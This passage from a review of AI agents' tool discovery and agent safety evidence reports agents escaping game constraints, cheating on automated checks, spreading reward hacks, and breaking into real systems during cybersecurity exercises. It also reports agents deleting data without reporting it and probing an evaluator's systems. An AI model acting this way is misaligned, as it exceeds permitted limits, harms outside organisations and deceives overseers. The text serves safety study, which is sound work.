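- *Recognition*, R: the probability that it builds the tool once it has the parts.
- *Efficiency*, E: the probability that it completes the task once it has built the tool.
- *Grind*, G: the probability that it completes the task without the tool.

Every success happens either with the tool or without it. Since the agent can build the tool only if it has the parts, the probability of succeeding with the tool is C · R · E. The overall probability of success is therefore

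S = C · R · E + G

In the main test, the agent has to open about ten locked doors. Each time it examines a door, it gets a random key and a fragment of one of several kinds. Two of these kinds combine into a machine that produces the key to any door. With ten doors, the agent has 47 actions, which give it about an 81% chance of collecting all the keys by examining doors. Building the machine is more reliable, because even if the agent had to try every pair of four kinds of fragment, it would have a 99.1% chance of finding all four kinds in time.

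Curiosity and efficiency generally rose with model size, so a lack of them limited smaller models more. Recognition tended to fall as models got larger. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A second test isolates recognition. The agent has to do a long division and can call several tools with meaningless names. One of them gives the answer, and the others return "no result". The agent has the tools from the start and the right one solves the task immediately, so C = E = 1. For two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with G calculated by subtraction, the identity gives:

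| Model | S | C · R · E | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.46 | 1 · 0.29 · 1 = 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.88 | 1 · 0.02 · 1 = 0.02 | 0.86 |

The larger model succeeded almost twice as often but hardly ever found the tool, because it did the division itself. When the instructions stated that one tool could solve the problem, its recognition (R) rose from 0.02 to 0.60. R therefore depends on whether a model searches for a tool as well as whether it can find one. Not searching is reasonable for a model that nearly always gets the division right. That reason does not apply to the older Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, which solved none of the problems by hand. Its recognition was still only 0.06, and the same hint raised it to 0.85.

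Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before acting may look for tools more often.

### Keys and switches in a maze

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) tries to separate an agent's ability to work out what an object does from its ability to carry out a plan. The agent sees a maze from above and can take six actions, but is not told what the objects do. Some mazes have keys and doors, and others also have a switch that opens a gate. To open the gate, the agent has to stand on the switch and use the "toggle" action, which also opens doors. The two mechanisms take similar effort, but the switch's purpose is harder to guess because it is only a circle on the floor, while each key matches the colour of its door.

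| Models | Attempts | Solved | Solved with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6-27B | 150 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

The two newer models solved some mazes that took more than 75 actions, so plan length was no longer the main obstacle. But they treated unfamiliar objects like familiar ones. GPT-6 Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch and never toggled one while standing on it. With the older models, the agent stood on a working switch in 38 of 105 attempts, so reaching the switch was often not the problem.

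The study attributes the difference to discovery, but poor perception may account for part of the failure. The main test used only images, and on 15 separate mazes, removing the written description of the current state cut solutions from 27 to 5 out of 45. Explaining how each mechanism works did not help on those 15 mazes, with 25 solutions compared with 27. The study also tested only one unfamiliar mechanism and did not test people for comparison.

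The agent also had a short memory. It received the last few images and a summary of what had happened to the mechanisms, but no running conversation. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, worked out almost all of ARC-AGI-3's games, whose rules aren't explained, when its harness preserved its reasoning, so its failure with switches doesn't show that it can't discover how they work.

### Recall or discovery

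A language model that proposes using a saucepan as a hammer may be drawing on training text that describes this use. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) attributes language models' knowledge of affordances, the uses an object allows, mostly to texts that mention them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, tested how far models depend on such texts by hiding the object's name. The model gets eight possible uses and up to 20 yes-or-no questions about properties such as shape and material, and must identify the use that applies. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 45.9% of games, compared with 64.2% for people. When given the name and asked to choose a use, the models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%.

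That is good evidence for recall, though the name does not explain all of the difference. Without the name, a model also has to ask useful questions, and the models learned very little from questions after about the fifth. The difficulty of rare uses in CreativityBench also suggests recall, as does an early version of the Lomekwi test that used invented words as labels. Claude Opus made up a fantasy game around those words, including a "wardbane" and hints that the test had never given. This stopped when the labels were changed to single letters.

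The same experiment by Jiang and colleagues provides the best evidence that models can also reason from properties. They showed each of four models the questions and answers from games it had won, and asked it what the object was. The models failed in about 90% of cases, so they had usually found the use without identifying the object. In 30 other games, the researchers changed a property, for example by making a blade soft, so that a different use became correct. The models chose the old answer in at most 16.7% of these games. The right use was always on the list, so this shows that models can select a use from properties but doesn't show that they can come up with one.

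Learning by trial is stronger evidence of discovery. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model trained to explore a simulated household picks up a book, tries to take a laptop as well, and learns from the failure that it can carry only one object. A²-VLA's agent rejected two plausible ways of holding the hook because they failed in simulation. Training alone could have supplied the answer in both cases, but each agent used the results of its attempts to decide.

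Recall is useful for suggesting what to try, as long as the agent gives up suggestions that fail. Claude Opus 5.5 often kept trying them. In the maze, the agent has to stand on a key to pick it up, whereas in the widely used software the maze is based on, it picks up a key from the square next to it. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up keys from the next square 570 times, and while standing on one only 7 times.

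## Evidence on safety from agents at work, 2025 and 2026

Language-model agents have bypassed real limits in ways similar to the invented example of the robot that takes a laboratory door off its hinges. Other agents have done harm because they held on to a false belief. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and only part of it concerns agents that change their model or add actions to it.

### A second copy of the game

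Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 agent writes a program that simulates each game and plans with it. In May 2026 he reported that an audit of older runs had found the agent sometimes used information from outside the game. In one run with GPT-5.4, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that did not count towards its score. In a run with GPT-5.5, it appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the internet. In several other runs, it tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful.

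Simpler agents with fewer constraints did such things more often, though Rodionov gives no rates. This may be because the full agent had to write its own simulator and so had less use for another one.

Rodionov describes these cases as unintended channels of information, not as changes to the agent's action set. In planning terms, though, starting a second copy is an action that the rules of the game did not list. The agent did not have to learn this action because it could already run any program, and nobody can list everything that such an agent can do. Forbidding particular commands would therefore have the same weakness as forbidding open(lab_door).

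Rodionov removed the game's real name from the agent's surroundings, cut off general internet access and made the game server reject a second copy. The agent's published scores come from this stricter setup, so it did not need the shortcuts to do well. He notes that the new controls do not guarantee protection against a more capable agent.

### Unsafe lessons from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether an agent becomes less safe as it learns, even if all its lessons come from harmless tasks. Their agents store short lessons in a memory and retrieve the three most relevant ones at each step. The language model itself stays the same. The experiment had three stages:

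1. The agent receives harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judges how often it acts on them.
2. The agent builds up its memory from ordinary web or household tasks.
3. The agent receives harmful instructions again, now with its memory.

The table shows how often four of the seven language models acted on harmful instructions:

| Language model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
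|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks, by between 1.8 and 14 points.

A longer prompt can also change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The agents acted on an average of 41.2% of the harmful web tasks without a memory, 53.4% with lessons and 42.6% with the extra instructions, across five models. The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase.

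The researchers also read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons described steps that were harmless in their original setting, such as lighting something, or general procedures such as "open, then place". They covered how to continue a task but not when to stop. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. This made the agent more capable rather than less cautious, since it could now complete harmful tasks it had previously failed for technical reasons.

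Storing examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents also refused harmless requests more often. Zhao and colleagues call their agents self-evolving, although the agents change only their memory of how to do things, which resembles Voyager's skill library more than a new operator.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) concerns new actions more directly. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite two of its results in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. Agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with security weaknesses in over 76% of cases. For example, an agent may write a tool for uploading and sharing files during a harmless task, then reuse it later on private files. Agents also failed to reject malicious tools from outside in about 93% of cases. These figures don't measure how often harm followed.

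Agents that share their work can pass on shortcuts too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six language models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid studied the spread of a behaviour, but a shared library of skills could spread an unsafe action in the same way.

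### More tools, and more of them written with AI

Agents also gain actions when people publish tools for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting language models to other software. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.

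The share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Stein estimates use from downloads, and a downloaded tool may never run. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. One such tool allows a very large number of actions, so counting tools understates how much agents can do. Most action tools serve tasks of medium consequence, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

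Stein found signs of AI help in the code of 36% of the tools. Developers publish tools in packages called servers, and the share of new servers written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures include tools that developers asked coding agents to write, so they don't show that agents extended their own action vocabularies during a task. Stein treats tools that AI both devises and writes as a future possibility.

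Users report far more harm from ordinary actions than from agents that modify themselves. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, placing 622 under destructive actions and 24 under self-modification. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a changed memory. Few agents may modify themselves, so the counts are weak evidence of how dangerous self-modification is when it happens.

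### Holding on to a false belief

Failure to revise a model can do serious harm as well. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, examines three of them in depth:

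| Model | False belief | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet | Broke into other parties' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
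| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has assessed this incident only briefly.

Anthropic first described the incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At that time, the company considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly called the internet a simulation. It now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic does not describe the incidents as failures to revise a world model, but they fit that description, since each model had a false picture of its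 situation despite having evidence against it.

To test whether a correct picture of the situation would have prevented the harm, Anthropic reran the models from points in the recorded incidents with altered evidence. When Opus 4.7 received clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck in the original incident.

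Mythos 5's stated belief is also doubtful. Separate copies of the model that saw single results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. A better model of the situation, then, would probably have helped Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, however, was also willing to continue even when it considered real harm possible, and it looked for another approach whenever one failed. Its case is therefore evidence about the danger of agents finding new methods, as well as of keeping old beliefs.

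Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better or worse on a real system.

### Does resourcefulness bring rule-breaking?

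In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures that contradict the idea that the ability to find new routes to a goal necessarily makes agents break rules. If it did, the most capable agents should cheat often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

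| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The file's deletion is a side effect in the planning sense, and the agent needed no new action to cause it. Gray Swan classes the behaviour as reward hacking, not as a change to the agent's model.

GPT-6.2 Astra also mastered the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with a suitable harness, so a model can be excellent at working out unfamiliar rules and rarely cheat on ordinary tasks. This one case shows that resourcefulness doesn't always lead to rule-breaking, though capability could still make cheating more likely, or more harmful when it occurs. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 tasks.

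The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear relation between capability and cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so these three models may not differ. AISI concludes that how developers train a model substantially influences cheating.

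Measured rates of cheating depend on how well the testers detect it. AISI regards its own rates as lower bounds. When asked about their cheating, the models it tested described it as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one, because human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable.

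Ordinary tasks may also be the wrong way to test how an agent behaves at an impasse. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to reach the institute's own test systems from outside, though it did no damage. In planning terms, this was an impasse because no permitted actions could complete the task. Anthropic's exercise, in which roughly 80% of runs were harmful, had the same structure. An agent would be safer if it could recognise and report that such a task is impossible, but a failed search alone doesn't prove that no solution exists.

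### The ratchet and unpredictability arguments

In June 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues argued that agents which write their own tools will gain dangerous abilities and keep them. They call this a capability ratchet. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent adds a tool when it helps with a task.
2. It keeps the tools that improve its measured performance. Safety checks cost time and sometimes block a task, so they tend to drop out unless the measure rewards safety.
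3. Nothing rewards the agent for giving up a useful ability, so a dangerous but useful tool stays.
4. Later versions of the agent inherit the tools and combine them.

Lin and colleagues base this argument on incentives and have not tested it by following a growing tool library over many generations. They assume that each generation loses 1% of its safety, and calculate that the loss would reach about 40% after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, unsafe behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off without falling back, although safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. These results are better evidence that the damage lasts than that safety falls at a constant rate.

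The third step is too strong as a general rule. A large library slows planning, which gives designers a reason to shrink it. Lorang and colleagues' robot arm, for example, gradually stopped using operators that did not improve its reward. A person can also delete a program, whereas changes to a neural network's weights are hard to reverse precisely, as Lin and colleagues note. But selection by reward would keep an unsafe tool that earns a high reward. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, for agents whose designers reward only success and never remove anything.

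Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, measured something closer to a ratchet, though for memory instead of tools. An agent based on GPT-4.1 mini had a written description of itself as careful. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent store memories under it, then restored the original description but kept the memories. On five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the agent showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was

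(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived. The test was small and used a single model family. It shows that undoing the visible change is not enough, but it does not show that the change was irreversible, because Tallam deliberately left the memories in place.

The argument for emergent unpredictability is that agents can combine tools in too many ways for anyone to test them all. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends emails are each useful, but an agent that uses them together can leak private data. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Longer sequences multiply the possibilities further. Lin and colleagues conclude that some unsafe behaviour is unavoidable.

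The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Many combinations do nothing new, and a planner can work out what a sequence of operators does without trying it, as long as the model lists their effects. The danger comes from effects that the model leaves out, which rules written in an old vocabulary also miss. Lin and colleagues cite the ToolEmu test, in which even the safest agents produced potentially severe failures 23.9% of the time. That figure covers agents using the tools they already have, so it doesn't measure how quickly failures increase as agents gain more tools.

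Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Safety in Embodied AI*, that each layer of ability added to a robot brings new vulnerabilities. They use this claim to organise over 500 papers but do not measure it. A system with more ways to fail also does not necessarily fail more often, as Gray Swan's figures on cheating show.

### What safeguards cost in ability

No study compares the main safeguards on the same agent. Their costs have to be pieced together from different experiments, and some are only plausible estimates:

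| Safeguard | Main cost in ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each new action | The agent waits, or does without the action | Effect measured in one test, cost not measured |
| The agent tries the action in simulation first | Computing time, and no help where the simulator is wrong | Measured for unfamiliar tools |
| The system records where each tool came from | Little, mostly storage and administration | Argued |
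| The system removes unused tools | The agent has to relearn them if it needs them again | Argued |

*Approval* stops an unsafe action before its first use. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, puts new skills in a queue until the user agrees to them. When Lin and colleagues gave it 40 harmful test inputs, the queue held all 40. They count this as complete protection, which assumes that users then refuse them. The test did not measure how many useful skills the queue would also have delayed. Reviewing the 9,049 operators that SPOTTER produced in one experiment would take a person about 151 hours at one minute each, and the longest operators would probably take more than a minute. Approval is more practical for rare and consequential additions, or for a whole class of actions at once.

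*Trial in simulation* can improve ability, as it did when A²-VLA's robot used unfamiliar tools. But the robot needed a simulated copy of each tool, and a simulator does not show harm that its designers left out. The trial must also be isolated from the real world. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. An agent that often works in realistic simulations may also more easily dismiss a real system as another simulation, though Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training.

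*Records of origin* let a person find out which experience produced a tool and what else depends on it, which Tallam's result suggests is necessary for undoing a change. They leave all of the agent's actions available, but they do not prevent the first harmful use. Vaid's experiments also show that labelling an item as rejected is not enough, since most agents copied a cheat with that label. The system would have to remove the rejected item from the shared record.

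Removing unused tools reduces the number of possible combinations. Cutting a library from 40 tools to 20 reduces the pairs from 780 to 190. However, the agent has to relearn any removed tool it later needs. Voyager took longer on new tasks without its skill library, although that comparison didn't test a trimmed library. Frequency of use is also a poor guide to safety, because the agent would keep a dangerous tool it uses every day, and an emergency stop it has never needed would be among the first tools removed.
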